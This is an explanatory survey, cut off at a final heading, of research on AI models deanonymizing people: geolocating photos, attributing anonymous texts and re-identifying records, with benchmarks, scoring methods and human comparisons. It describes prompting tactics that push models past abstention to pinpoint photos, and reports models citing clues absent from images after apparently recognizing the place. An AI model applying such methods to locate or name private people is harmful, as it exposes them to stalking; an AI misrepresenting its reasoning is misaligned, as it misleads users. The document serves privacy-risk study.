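# How well AI reasoning models identify people from photos, writing and scattered details

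## What deanonymization is and how it is scored

Deanonymization means identifying the person behind a photo, text or account that carries no name. Detectives, journalists and stalkers did it by hand long before computers could help. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well AI language models do it. More recent tests cover reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer.

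Ines, an invented example, is a veterinary nurse in a port town. She posts a photo of the view from her balcony, with no caption or location data. She writes an unsigned review of a clinic she has just left. For six years she has also posted on a forum under a username, talking about night shifts, rowing and a sister who moved to Canada. None of these posts includes her name.

Geolocation means estimating where a photo, such as the balcony picture, was taken from its visible content. The answer is a point on a map, so it can be nearly right. Authorship attribution means naming the person who wrote a text, such as the clinic review. People have long used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, for this task, and the name is either right or wrong. Re-identification means matching a record or profile stripped of names, such as the forum history, to a particular person. It depends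 more on what Ines says in her posts than on her writing style. Her job, town and sport are indirect identifiers, which are details that don't identify a person on their own but reduce the number of people it could be.

In real life these problems overlap. A balcony photo can reveal which building someone lives in, and knowing that the person is a veterinary nurse who rows may then be enough to identify them. Tests keep the problems separate, partly because each needs a different answer key: coordinates for a photo, a known author for a text, and a verified identity for a profile.

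Identifications also differ in how far they go. Working out that the forum user is a nurse in a port town is attribute inference, and thousands of people may fit that description. Showing that she also runs an account on a recipe site links the two accounts but may leave both unnamed. She is named only when someone attaches "Ines" and a surname. News reports tend to use "deanonymized" for all of these. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between naming the owner of an account, linking two pseudonymous accounts (accounts with a lasting username that is not publicly tied to a legal identity), and searching for a known person's hidden account, as a stalker might. Linking can still do harm, because if the recipe account ever carries her name, the forum history will be tied to that name too.

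### Why a few details are enough

The United States had about 248 million residents in 1990. Twenty-eight independent facts, each true of half the residents, would narrow that population to about one person. Most facts about a person rule out far more than half. A full date of birth alone reduces the number of candidates by a factor of tens of thousands.

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census counts, broken down by area and age band, to estimate that 87% of the US population likely had a unique combination of five-digit zip code, birth date and gender. The share was 53% with town in place of zip code, and 18% with county. Sweeney called such a combination a quasi-identifier.

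Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and found 54,805 voters on it. Two genders, five zip codes and 36,500 birth dates over a hundred years make 2 × 5 × 36,500 = 365,000 possible combinations, nearly seven for each voter. If every combination were equally likely, about 86% of voters would have one to themselves. They are not equally likely, so the true share must be lower. At the time, 44 states required the collection of hospital data, often with the patient's zip code, birth date and gender but no name, and many gave or sold copies to others, including researchers. The voter list also had names and addresses, so anyone with both files could match them on the shared fields and find a named person's diagnosis.

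Golle repeated the exercise on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%, well below the earlier 87%. By either estimate, most Americans can be singled out by three ordinary facts.

Film ratings can identify people, even though they look less identifying than zip codes and birthdays. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings from 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names, and it said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably could not identify their own records reliably. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that a stranger who knew only a little about a subscriber could find that subscriber's record. Their method scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows, giving obscure films more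 weight than popular ones. It declares a match only if the best record scores far enough above the runner-up. Eight ratings, of which two could be wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%.

It works because such data are sparse. Each subscriber has rated a tiny fraction of all films, and for the vast majority, no other record in the file resembles theirs. Those percentages come from a simulation in which the researchers drew the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves. They also ran a small trial with real outside data, which they called a proof of concept. Among a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, they found two apparent matches in the Netflix data. They could not confirm either match, but each scored far above the next-best candidate (by 28 and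 15 standard deviations).

People's movements are at least as distinctive as their tastes. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from one and a half million people. Four points, each recording the hour and the phone antenna area a person was in, were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little, because the share of people singled out fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution. At that rate, data ten times coarser would still single out about four-fifths as many people (10 to the power of −0.1 is 0.79).

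The 95% figure is specific to that dataset. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75% of people in phone records from Shenzhen, where people made far fewer calls. Larger populations also lower the figure, but by less than one might hope. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* tested 63 versions of a statistical model, and the lowest estimate was that 43% of people would be unique among 20 million.

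All of these results concern whether a record is unique. To name the person behind a unique record, someone must find a second source that has the same details and a name. Sweeney used the voter list. For Ines, that source might be a rowing club's results page or a clinic's staff list.

### Practical obscurity

Most people's real protection has been the difficulty of finding information about them. Lawyers call this practical obscurity, after a 1989 US Supreme Court decision. Journalists had asked the FBI for the rap sheet (the record of arrests, charges and convictions) of a man with alleged ties to organized crime. Each entry was public at some courthouse or police station. In an opinion available on FindLaw, the justices held that the compiled sheet differed from the scattered entries because a diligent search across the country is so much harder than reading one computerized summary,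 and that the FBI could withhold it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) advised federal agencies to apply the same standard whenever they weighed the public availability of personal information.

Practical obscurity depends on the effort a search takes, so it weakens whenever searching gets easier. This began well before language models. Ardia, in *Privacy and Court Records*, links its loss in the courts to online access. But a search engine finds only what somebody thinks to type in. A person with time to spare still had to read six years of Ines's posts, notice what could identify her and decide where to look next.

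The first sign that language models could take over that job came from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine models on the comments from 520 Reddit profiles. The models had to infer eight attributes, including location, age, occupation and income. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). In one example, a commuter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

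The researchers in this experiment made the answer key by reading the profiles themselves, and they dropped the labels they felt unsure of. They didn't check the labels with the Reddit users, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers. The models inferred attributes but did not name anyone. Staab and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could match those attributes against public sources such as voter records. This is Sweeney's method, with a language model inferring one of the two sets of data being matched. Lermen and colleagues have since automated the whole process, from posts to name.

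Much of this depends on a broad memory of places, slang, institutions and people in the public record, which GPT-4 had before reasoning models existed. A reasoning model has more ways to use that memory. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that break a task into steps, compare hypotheses and refine the answer as evidence accumulates. Given Ines's balcony, such a model might infer a climate from the plants, a country from the road markings and a short list of towns from the colours of a ferry.

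The ferry may be only a few pixels wide, so a model may need image tools to make it out. The models in OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), o3 and o4-mini, could crop, zoom and rotate a picture while reasoning. (OpenAI has since retired both from ChatGPT, so tests on them describe an old generation.) Web search then lets a model check a guess against the ferry company's routes, or look up something it never learned. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore assume an attacker with no training in geolocation, only access to a good model and somebody's public photos. A patient expert could follow the same clues, but using the model saves hours of work.

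### Precision, recall and abstention

Suppose a test contains 100 people who can be identified. A model names 40 of them, 36 correctly, and declines to name the other 60.

- Precision is the share of the identifications offered that are correct: 36 out of 40, or 90%.
- Recall is the share of identifiable people who are correctly identified: 36 out of 100, or 36%.
- Abstention is declining to name anyone, or any place. The model abstained on 60%.

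Someone who has just received a name from a model should care about precision, the share of the model's identifications that are correct, because a wrong name points to a stranger. Recall matters more to someone running a forum, since it is closer to the share of users at risk. Each number is of little use without the other. For example, a model that correctly names one obvious person out of 100 and then stops has a precision of 100% but a recall of 1%.

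Precision and recall also trade off. Most systems attach a confidence score to each guess, and the operator sets a threshold below which the system abstains. With a lower threshold, the same model might name 80 of the same 100 people and get 56 right, so precision drops to 70% and recall rises to 56%. Because changing the threshold shifts both numbers without changing the model's ability, researchers often fix the precision and report the recall at that level. In the example, recall at 90% precision is 36%. Lermen and colleagues report recall this way, at precisions as high as 99%, reasoning that an attack's usefulness depends on how rare its false alarms are.

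Two features of a test can inflate these numbers. The first is the size of the candidate pool, which is the set of people or accounts searched for a match. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates and almost never with 10,000. The second is the share of targets who are in the pool. Precision will be lower in a search where most targets have no match than in a test where all of them do. Some papers also allow several guesses. "Top-1" accuracy counts only the first guess, while "top-3" counts a success if any of three is right. GPT-4 scored 85% on the Reddit profiles by top-1 and 95% by top-3.

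### Distance scores for photos

Since a location can be nearly right, photo tests measure the share of pictures that a model places within a given distance of the truth. Shi and colleagues use five distances, each with a rough everyday meaning. They also report GeoScore, a scale from the online game GeoGuessr, in which players guess where a street scene is. A guess that is d kilometres off earns 5,000 × exp(−d / 1492.7) points. The right-hand column gives the points for a guess at each of the five distances.

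| Error | Rough meaning | GeoScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | street | 4,997 |
| 25 km | city | 4,917 |
| 200 km | region | 4,373 |
| 750 km | country | 3,025 |
| 2,500 km | continent | 937 |

GeoScore suits a game, but it is nearly useless for measuring privacy risk at short distances, which matter most, because finding Ines's street scores less than 2% more than finding her city. The share of guesses within 1 km is a better guide to whether someone could turn up at her door. Median error, the distance within which half the guesses fall, is also common. Mean error is less informative alone because a few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate it.

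Luo and colleagues take their threshold from California's privacy law, which treats data that can place a person within 1,850 feet (564 metres) as "precise geolocation" and therefore sensitive. They also record how often a model gives a usable address rather than abstaining. This rate matters when comparing models because their precise-geolocation score is a share of all the photos, including those the model didn't answer for. If a model answers for half the photos and 20% of those answers are within the limit, it scores 10%. A model that often refuses can therefore look safe on this score even if the answers it does give are accurate.

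Luo and colleagues combine the response rate and location errors into one score, GLARE, which measures how much a model's answers shrink the area where the photographer might be. Leaving aside a small term for answering, GLARE is the response rate times log₂(A / (π × median error × mean error)), where A is the land area of the Earth. Each bit represents one halving of the area. A model that always answers, with a median error of 1 km and a mean error of 100 km, gets about 18.9 bits. Luo and colleagues multiply scores by 100 for easier comparison, so their tables would show this one as roughly 1,890.

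## Testing how well a model locates a photo

In April 2025, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's o3, Sam Patterson, a Master-ranked GeoGuessr player, played five rounds against the model and narrowly lost. To check whether o3 was reading location data stored in the image files, Patterson added false GPS coordinates to them, but o3 still based its answers on the scenery.

The experiment's five Street View scenes are too few to show how exposed Ines's balcony photo is, and they are not the kind of picture she posts. A sound test needs realistic photos, a fixed question, the option of not answering, a score based on distance from the true location, and human results for comparison. It should also leave the model no way to find the answer except from the photo.

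### Choosing the photos

Older test sets rely heavily on landmarks, which make the task too easy, and on Street View, which can make it too hard. Luo and colleagues point out that researchers often use low-resolution Street View frames, which lose detail that a phone camera would keep. According to Epoch AI, GeoBench uses photos from five GeoGuessr maps, only one of which is a collection of users' own pictures.

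Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos from four existing collections and their own albums. The photos cover six world regions, though 199 are from North America. An image-matching model scored how closely each photo matched phrases such as "a photo of a landmark", and the researchers discarded those with high scores. They then checked the rest by eye and removed famous sights and anything else that directly revealed the location.

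Famous places easily end up in tests meant to exclude them. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) was meant to use unremarkable spots in ordinary city streets, and it limited how famous a site could be. Its program still picked the Anne Frank House and the Brandenburg Gate. The database listed places in order of fame and the program took the first three with enough photos, so shuffling the list fixed the problem.

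Unpublished photos are best for these tests, because a model could find a published photo online next to the answer. The investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025 on 25 of its own holiday photos. When it repeated the trial two months later, it left out five photos because it had published them in the meantime, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

### Leaving only the picture

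Phones can write GPS coordinates into a photo file, so the tester has to remove them. Adding false coordinates, as Patterson did, is a useful extra check. If the model's answers shift to the false location, it is using the coordinates in the file.

Some vehicle cameras print coordinates on the image itself, and stripping the file's metadata doesn't remove them. Zhang and Wang found nine images with printed coordinates among 429 candidates. A human reviewer excluded eight of the nine, and an AI reviewer flagged six.

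In a bigger dataset, nobody looks at every image, so photos that give away their location can slip in and distort the scores. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 5,000 photos from OpenStreetView-5M, a benchmark of street-level pictures, and found readable coordinates on 274 of them. They left those photos out of one check but kept them in the main results, where the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 4.36% of photos within 1 km and only 4.90% within 25 km. A model working from scenery should place far more photos within 25 km than within 1 km, so Qwen was probably reading the coordinates.

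Clues from the account are harder to spot. Some chatbots store information about their users between conversations. If Ines tests her balcony photo in the same account where she asked about ferry times last week, the chatbot may name her town without using the picture. She should use a new account with memory switched off, and leave out captions and usernames.

Zhang and Wang's main experiment tested how much a little context affects a model's answer. They showed five models street photos from 109 sites, along with a true but vague remark that the user had taken the photo near some place 0.5 to 6 km away. When the photo was hard to place, the models typically answered with the hinted place itself, so the typical error equalled the hint's distance from the true location. Across all sites, they named the hinted place almost as often when it was more than 3 km away (24.6% of answers) as when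 it was within 1.5 km (27.4%).

Hints can also hurt. At sites with easily placed pictures, gemini-3.6-flash was about 8 points less accurate with a nearby hint than with none.

Models did just as badly when Zhang and Wang asked them whether a photo came from within 150 metres of a named place. The usual standard for telling true claims from false ones is roughly accepting 69% of the true claims and 31% of the false ones. No model met it when the false claims were off by a street or so. When the models wrongly accepted a claim, they gave a confidence of 80% or more in 84% of cases. A chatbot's yes is therefore very weak evidence that a photo was taken at a suspected address.

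### Wording the question and allowing no answer

Luo and colleagues asked every model the same short question and required an address in a fixed format. The wording of the question changes the result. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini directly for a photo's location, it placed 7.62% of photos within 1 km of their true location. Adding web search raised that to 11.05%. Also having the model list the visible clues first and then narrow the location from country to street raised it to 16.95%. A test that used only the direct question would have measured less than half of the accuracy a persistent user could get.

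The test should also allow "I don't know" as an answer, since ordinary users will get that answer too. Zhang and Wang found that models declined to name a building in 43.6% of responses when allowed to, and in 1.6% when the answer format ruled it out. Running both versions is useful because the free version measures what a casual user sees, while the forced one comes closer to what the model could reveal to someone who presses it for an answer.

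A model can often fail to give a location even when it is able to work one out. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of photos, with a median error of 400 metres. The researchers then retried the photos it had left blank, this time having it reason about the clues before answering. It answered for 74% of them and placed 11.6% within California's legal limit of 1,850 feet.

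### From country to street

People who are good at locating photos work from the general to the particular. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, located a photo of a road. A distant house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or the neighbouring Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu chose Galicia. Casapu usually starts with features that are the same throughout a country, such as roads and electricity poles, then looks at plants, landscape and architecture.

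Models' explanations of their own reasoning are similar. Shi and colleagues counted the clues in Gemini-3-Flash's explanations for photos it had located well. The percentages are shares of photos.

| Clues cited for roughly located photos (within 200 km) | Clues cited for precisely located photos (within 1 km) |
|---|---|
| Type of environment, 80% | Signs, 69% |
| Plants, 75% | Small infrastructure, 66% |
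| Climate, 75% | Building architecture, 56% |
| Terrain, 48% | Road infrastructure, 55% |
| Residential architecture, 20% | Language or script, 33% |

So the plants on Ines's balcony might give away her region, while the lettering on a shop across the road gives away her street.

Lettering can help a model locate a photo even when it doesn't include a place name. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a photo showed three shop and restaurant signs in an upscale outdoor shopping area. Businesses like these have branches in many cities, but the model matched the combination to a single district of Austin, Texas. It then named an apartment building as the photographer's viewpoint. The combination of businesses served as a quasi-identifier, like the combinations of personal details, including birth dates, in Sweeney's work.

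A model's explanation of how it located a photo is less reliable than it looks, though. For *GeoRC*, a benchmark of geolocation reasoning, expert GeoGuessr players wrote 800 explanations of how to locate 500 scenes. When models wrote such explanations, they often cited writing, infrastructure or plants that weren't in the picture. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that the invented details tend to fit the correct answer suspiciously well. He believes the models recognize the place first and then look for supporting evidence.

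Covering a clue and asking the model again is a better way to find out whether the clue matters. Luo and colleagues showed o3 a waterside photo from Suzhou, China, and it identified the church from a stainless-steel cross. With the cross covered, it could name only the city. When a photo had several good clues, o3 could sometimes still locate it with one of them covered.

### DoxBench

The most thorough privacy test so far is DoxBench, the set of 500 photos used in *Doxing via the Lens*. Luo and colleagues took the photos with iPhones, on foot and from cars, around San Francisco, San Jose, Sacramento, Los Angeles, Irvine and San Diego. They staged and posed for more than 100 scenes themselves, including selfies. The phones' GPS records provided the correct locations. They graded the photos by what a correct answer would expose.

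- Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from home. They can reveal where someone was at one moment.
- Level 2 photos show a home or the space right around it, such as a porch or a fenced yard, with nobody identifiable in the picture. The risk lasts longer, because the household will still be there next week.
- Level 3 photos show an identifiable person at home.

In a separate group of 46 photos, the location clues are mainly in reflections, such as those in a car body or a window. The researchers had in mind a case reported in 2019, in which a stalker worked out a Japanese singer's address from the reflection in her eyes.

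A circle with a radius of 1,850 feet covers almost exactly one square kilometre. Luo and colleagues describe the legal category as covering location data that comes from a device, so a guess from a photo may not fall under it. The distance is still a sensible choice for measuring danger, because a circle that size includes a neighbourhood and someone who gets that close can look for the house on foot.

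268 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, tried the same task. They could search the internet but had less than six months' experience with geolocation. The table compares them with some of the 13 models. The answer rates and median errors are for one guess.

| | Usable answers | Median error | Within 1,850 ft, one guess | Within 1,850 ft, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
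| Untrained people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.01% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.73% | 21.97% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.40% | 22.03% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.73% | 20.09% |
| GPT-4.1 (not a reasoning model) | 83% | 6.1 km | 13.84% | 19.42% |
| o4-mini | 54% | 7.0 km | 12.05% | 16.96% |
| Claude Opus 4 (with reasoning) | 16% | 3.4 km | 4.85% | 9.03% |

The seven reasoning models placed an average of 11.61% of photos within walking distance of the right spot with one guess, and 14.95% with three. Those averages include two Claude models that seldom answered. The other five averaged 14.6% and 18.1%, against 6% for the untrained people. These five still failed to get that close on about five photos in six, but they more than doubled the untrained people's success rate and cut the typical error from roughly the distance to the next city to a few kilometres.

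GPT-4.1 did better than o4-mini, a reasoning model, which suggests that being a reasoning model is not the most important factor in locating photos. Knowing what places look like helps a lot.

The most sensitive photos were the hardest to locate. With one guess, the share of photos located within 1,850 feet fell by about 11 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 2, and by about 3 more from Level 2 to Level 3. For reflections, the share was only 3.54%. This is mildly reassuring for Ines, whose balcony would count as Level 2, but the researchers took no photos inside private homes, so they can't say what could be learned from a bookshelf or a kitchen socket.

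Since all 500 photos come from California, the researchers also tested 50 Street View pictures from around the United States, including some from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four reasoning models without tools located an average of 16% of these pictures within the limit, which gives no sign that photos from California are unusually easy to locate.

### Reading a GLARE score

In Luo and colleagues' GLARE score, each bit halves the area where the photographer could be. Part of the score depends on how often the model answers. This part peaks at one bit for a model that answers half the time and is zero for a model that always answers, since nobody learns anything from the fact that it answered. If a model always answers, with a median error of 1 km and a mean error of 10 km, its score comes entirely from dividing the Earth's land area, 148 million square kilometres, by 31.4 square kilometres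 (π × 1 × 10).

log₂(148,000,000 / 31.4) ≈ 22.2 bits

The published tables give scores in hundredths of a bit, so this model would score about 2,220. With one guess, the untrained people scored 1,310, GPT-5 scored 1,634 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,702.

These numbers take all of the Earth's land as the starting point, but every DoxBench photo is from California, so a model can score well without working out which city a photo shows. If a model always answered "Fresno", in the middle of the state, and its median and mean errors were both about 300 km, it would score about 900, more than half of GPT-5's total.

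The GLARE score also depends heavily on the mean error, which Luo and colleagues calculated after removing outliers. For a model that always answers, cutting the mean error from 100 km to 10 km adds 3.3 bits, or about 330 points, which is as large as the gap between GPT-5 and the untrained people. GLARE is fine for ranking models within one test, but the share of answers within 1,850 feet is more useful to someone deciding whether to post a photo.

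### Ordinary photos from around the world

Results from October 2026 suggest that small, cheap models are now good at locating photos taken outside California. Shi and colleagues got the following results when they used their clue-listing method and web search on the 525 worldwide photos.

| | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.71% | 58.48% | 78.86% | 9 km | 521 km |
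| GPT-5-mini | 16.95% | 48.38% | 66.86% | 29 km | 1,321 km |

Locating each photo cost less than 20 cents. These models usually get the right part of the world and often the right city, but occasionally they are far off, which raises the mean error. Nothing in a single answer shows whether it is one of these misses.

The 16.95% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 17.40% on DoxBench, because a circle of 1 km radius has three times the area of one of 1,850 feet, and GPT-5 had neither the search nor the careful prompting used in the other test. In both tests, models often found the right city but found the right street in only a minority of cases.

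Newer models given a plainer prompt have similar accuracy. On 4,536 Flickr photos, Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini-3.8-Flash located 24% to within 1 km and 41% to within 25 km. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the figures were 17% and 29%. Unlike Shi and colleagues, the researchers did not screen out landmarks, so their photos may well be easier to locate.

When a model answers in words, software must turn the place name into coordinates before the answer can be scored by distance, and this step can introduce errors. Zhang and Wang found four such faults in their own scoring, which together had reversed their main result. In one, the software recorded any answer no more specific than "Paris" as the centre of the city. One test site was 761 metres from that point, so "Paris" counted as a hit within a kilometre and raised the site's score by 20.7 points. In another, the software matched an ambiguous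 name to the most famous place with that name, producing an error of 16,609 km. The faults were not visible in the averages, and Zhang and Wang found them by reading individual answers.

### Which people to compare with

If the concern is that a chatbot gives stalkers a skill they lack, the model should be compared with untrained people, as in DoxBench. A comparison with champions instead shows how much room for improvement is left.

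Little research has tested how well models locate photos. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups. The models could turn, zoom and walk around in Street View. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, the score for a miss of 207 km. The better finalist in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 km. When Claude Opus 4.8 could not walk and saw only one panorama per round, its average rose to 4,646, or about 110 km.

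The conditions were unequal. The finalists had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps but had to state coordinates without a map. Taking the better of two human guesses also makes the humans look more accurate.

Low scores in this test often meant that a model had not answered. On 80 further locations that Mao and colleagues chose themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points because it often declined to guess. On the locations where it answered, it averaged 4,324, slightly more than GPT-5.4, which answered all 80 and averaged 4,221. GPT-5.2 may have answered mainly the easier ones, but its overall average of 1,243 doesn't show that it can't locate a photo.

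Models were also less accurate at street level in a separate task, in which Mao and colleagues asked them to name the country, state, city or street. The five strongest models named the right country in 82% to 89% of cases and the right street in 27% to 45%, though only 11 questions asked for a street.

Georgia Tech reports 96% accuracy for the expert team in the *GeoRC* project and 90% for the best model, but doesn't say how close a guess had to be. Casapu, who was on the team, thinks perhaps only a handful of players can still beat some of the top models.

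Some human baselines come from a different test than the one the models took. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* charts models' errors on 6,000 photos against the median errors of human GeoGuessr players. The human figures come from a 2024 study of people playing the game, not from a test on the same photos, so they are a rough guide at most.

### Recognizing the photographer instead of the place

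Many published rankings have a deeper flaw. Before general chatbots became good at geolocation, researchers built specialized systems that learn from, or search through, millions of photos with known locations, which Jiang and colleagues call the reference data. In five standard benchmarks, they counted how many test photos came from accounts that also had photos in the reference data.

| Benchmark | Test photos whose photographer is also in the reference data |
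|---|---|
| OpenStreetView-5M | 98.24% |
| YFCC4k | 75.29% |
| YFCC26k | 70.21% |
| MP16-Reason-Test | 55.95% |
| Im2GPS3k | 0% |

One person's photos tend to share a camera, shooting habits and a home region. A system can therefore locate a test photo by finding another picture from the same account and copying its location, and the benchmark will count this as geographic skill. OpenStreetView-5M keeps test photos at least 1 km away from training photos, but a car can drive much farther than that, so its photos can still appear in both sets. Im2GPS3k avoids this problem, but its 2,997 test photos come from just 198 people, so a few prolific photographers can sway the result.

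To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the reference data so that it contained no photos by the test photographers. They also made a control version of the same size by removing photos at random. Three specialized systems then had to name the country where photos from OpenStreetView-5M were taken. Their accuracy changed by at most 1.24 points with the control, but fell by 27 to 39 points when the test photographers were excluded. The drop was nearly as large in areas that still had reference photos, which suggests that it did not come mainly from places left without any.

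The rankings changed with it, and two general models overtook the two specialized systems that had led. These are the country scores for all four on the 5,000-photo sample.

| | Original reference data | Photographers separated | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK (specialized) | 73.6% | 46.9% | 1st, then 4th |
| GeoRanker (specialized) | 70.8% | 47.8% | 2nd, then 3rd |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 66.4% | 66.4% | 4th, then 1st |
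| GPT-6.1-Sol | 57.9% | 57.9% | 6th, then 2nd |

The general models score the same in both columns because they don't use the reference data. They also came first and second on YFCC4k once the photographers were separated. The old rankings would have led readers to worry about specialist software and underestimate widely available chatbots.

Recognizing the photographer shouldn't count as success in a test of geographic skill, but it may work well for a stalker. If Ines has posted other photos with their locations attached, a system can find her town by matching her new picture to her old ones. A careful tester would report accuracy separately for strangers and for people whose earlier photos are available.

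### Memorized places

General models can have this problem too, since their training data may include the test photos or the street imagery around them. Jiang and colleagues checked for it by counting suspiciously accurate answers. On YFCC4k, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol came within 10 metres of the true location on only about 0.5% of photos, compared with 14% for a specialized system whose database contained some of the test photos. Of the general models' 602 answers within 100 metres, only 13 matched the recorded coordinates to four decimal places. The two models therefore rarely reproduced stored coordinates, though their training data may still have included other pictures of the same streets.

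Models could also have memorized the championship rounds, which had been broadcast to the public. To check, Mao and colleagues compared scores on those rounds with scores on the 80 locations they had picked themselves. Nineteen of the 23 models did better on the new locations, the opposite of what memorization of the broadcasts would produce. However, the new locations are also from Street View, so this check can't rule out that models have learned Street View itself.

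Using photos newer than the model avoids most of the difficulty. Zhang and Wang designed their test so that others can regenerate it from street imagery captured after a chosen date. Someone testing only a handful of photos can take new ones around the neighbourhood with a phone.

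## Testing how well a model names the author of a text

Suppose the clinic's manager suspects four former employees of writing Ines's unsigned 300-word review and still has old emails from each. Stylometry could handle this kind of problem long before language models existed. The manager would count function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of", "but" and "so", in the review and the emails. People use these words at fairly steady rates whatever the subject, and seldom notice it. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such counts to attribute twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*, political essays from the 1780s, to James Madison. The other claimant, Alexander Hamilton, wrote "upon" far more often.

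Burrows' Delta is a common way to compare two writers. For each common word, take the rate at which a person uses it, subtract the average rate across all the texts, and divide by the standard deviation. The result is a z-score, which shows how unusual the person's rate is. The distance between writers A and B is the average gap between their z-scores over n words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

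If the comparison used only three words, the review might score 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, and Ines's emails 0.8, −0.3 and 0.0. Every gap is 0.2, so the distance, which is the average gap, is also 0.2. A colleague who scores −0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 is at a distance of (1.6 + 1.0 + 0.6) / 3, or about 1.07, so the manager would suspect Ines.

Real comparisons use many more words. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used Delta to compare the styles of AI models in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, measuring the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. This method would be hard to use on a 300-word review, where most of those words appear once or not at all. The manager also needs samples from everyone on the list, and the calculation will produce a nearest match even if the real author isn't on the list.

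### Five possible authors

A language model can identify an author from less text because it also uses the subject matter. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and the names of five researchers, one of whom had written it. They wanted to know whether a reviewer who already suspected a few people could use a model to get around double-blind review, which hides authors and reviewers from each other so that a famous name doesn't sway the verdict.

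The test used more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, published after the models' training data ended. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, ranked the right author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five machine learning papers each, were right 11% of the time.

The model named the right author roughly twice as often as random guessing would, which is right 20% of the time with five names. The paper presents the result as a nearly fourfold advantage over people. Chance is the safer comparison because the people scored below it, which suggests something may have been wrong with the human test.

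The results depended heavily on the choice of the four wrong names. Gloire and Mitra also had the model shortlist the fewest candidates whose combined probability, by its own estimate, reached 50%. The last column below shows how often a random shortlist of the same average size would include the author.

| Source of the four wrong names | Average shortlist | Shortlist includes the author | Random shortlist |
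|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in unrelated fields | 1.82 names | 84.1% | 36% |
| Same field, from the database Semantic Scholar | 1.95 names | 61.6% | 39% |
| Same field, from the database OpenAlex | 2.78 names | 51.5% | 56% |

The rival candidates from OpenAlex were the most similar to the true author, and against them the model's shortlist was no better than a random one. A test with random candidates mostly measures whether a model can distinguish writers from different fields, such as a cardiologist and a linguist. The clinic manager's problem is like the bottom row, because all four suspects are veterinary staff who worked in the same building.

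### Kelsey Piper's drafts

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who wrote it. The column was about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian television comedy. Piper gave Claude no list of names and no writing samples, but it correctly named her. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both widely read bloggers.

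*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, describes how Piper tried other kinds of writing because a political column by a political columnist is a fairly easy case. Claude also identified Piper from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT got the film review and the essay right, but attributed the novel to an established fantasy writer. Piper had switched memory off and used a private chat, and got the same result through the API, the programmers' interface to the model. A friend also got the same result on another computer, so a leak from Piper's account is unlikely.

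Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. When given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two other members, including Piper. When given further passages, it named other mutual friends. People in a social circle pick up each other's writing habits, so a wrong name can still reveal which circle the writer belongs to.

One reader of the article offered a less alarming explanation. Piper had written publicly about asking models to guess authors, so Claude may have learned that the person asking is often Piper. That could help explain its success with the old essay and the private chat, but not the successes with other people's writing that several writers soon reported.

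### Attempts to repeat it

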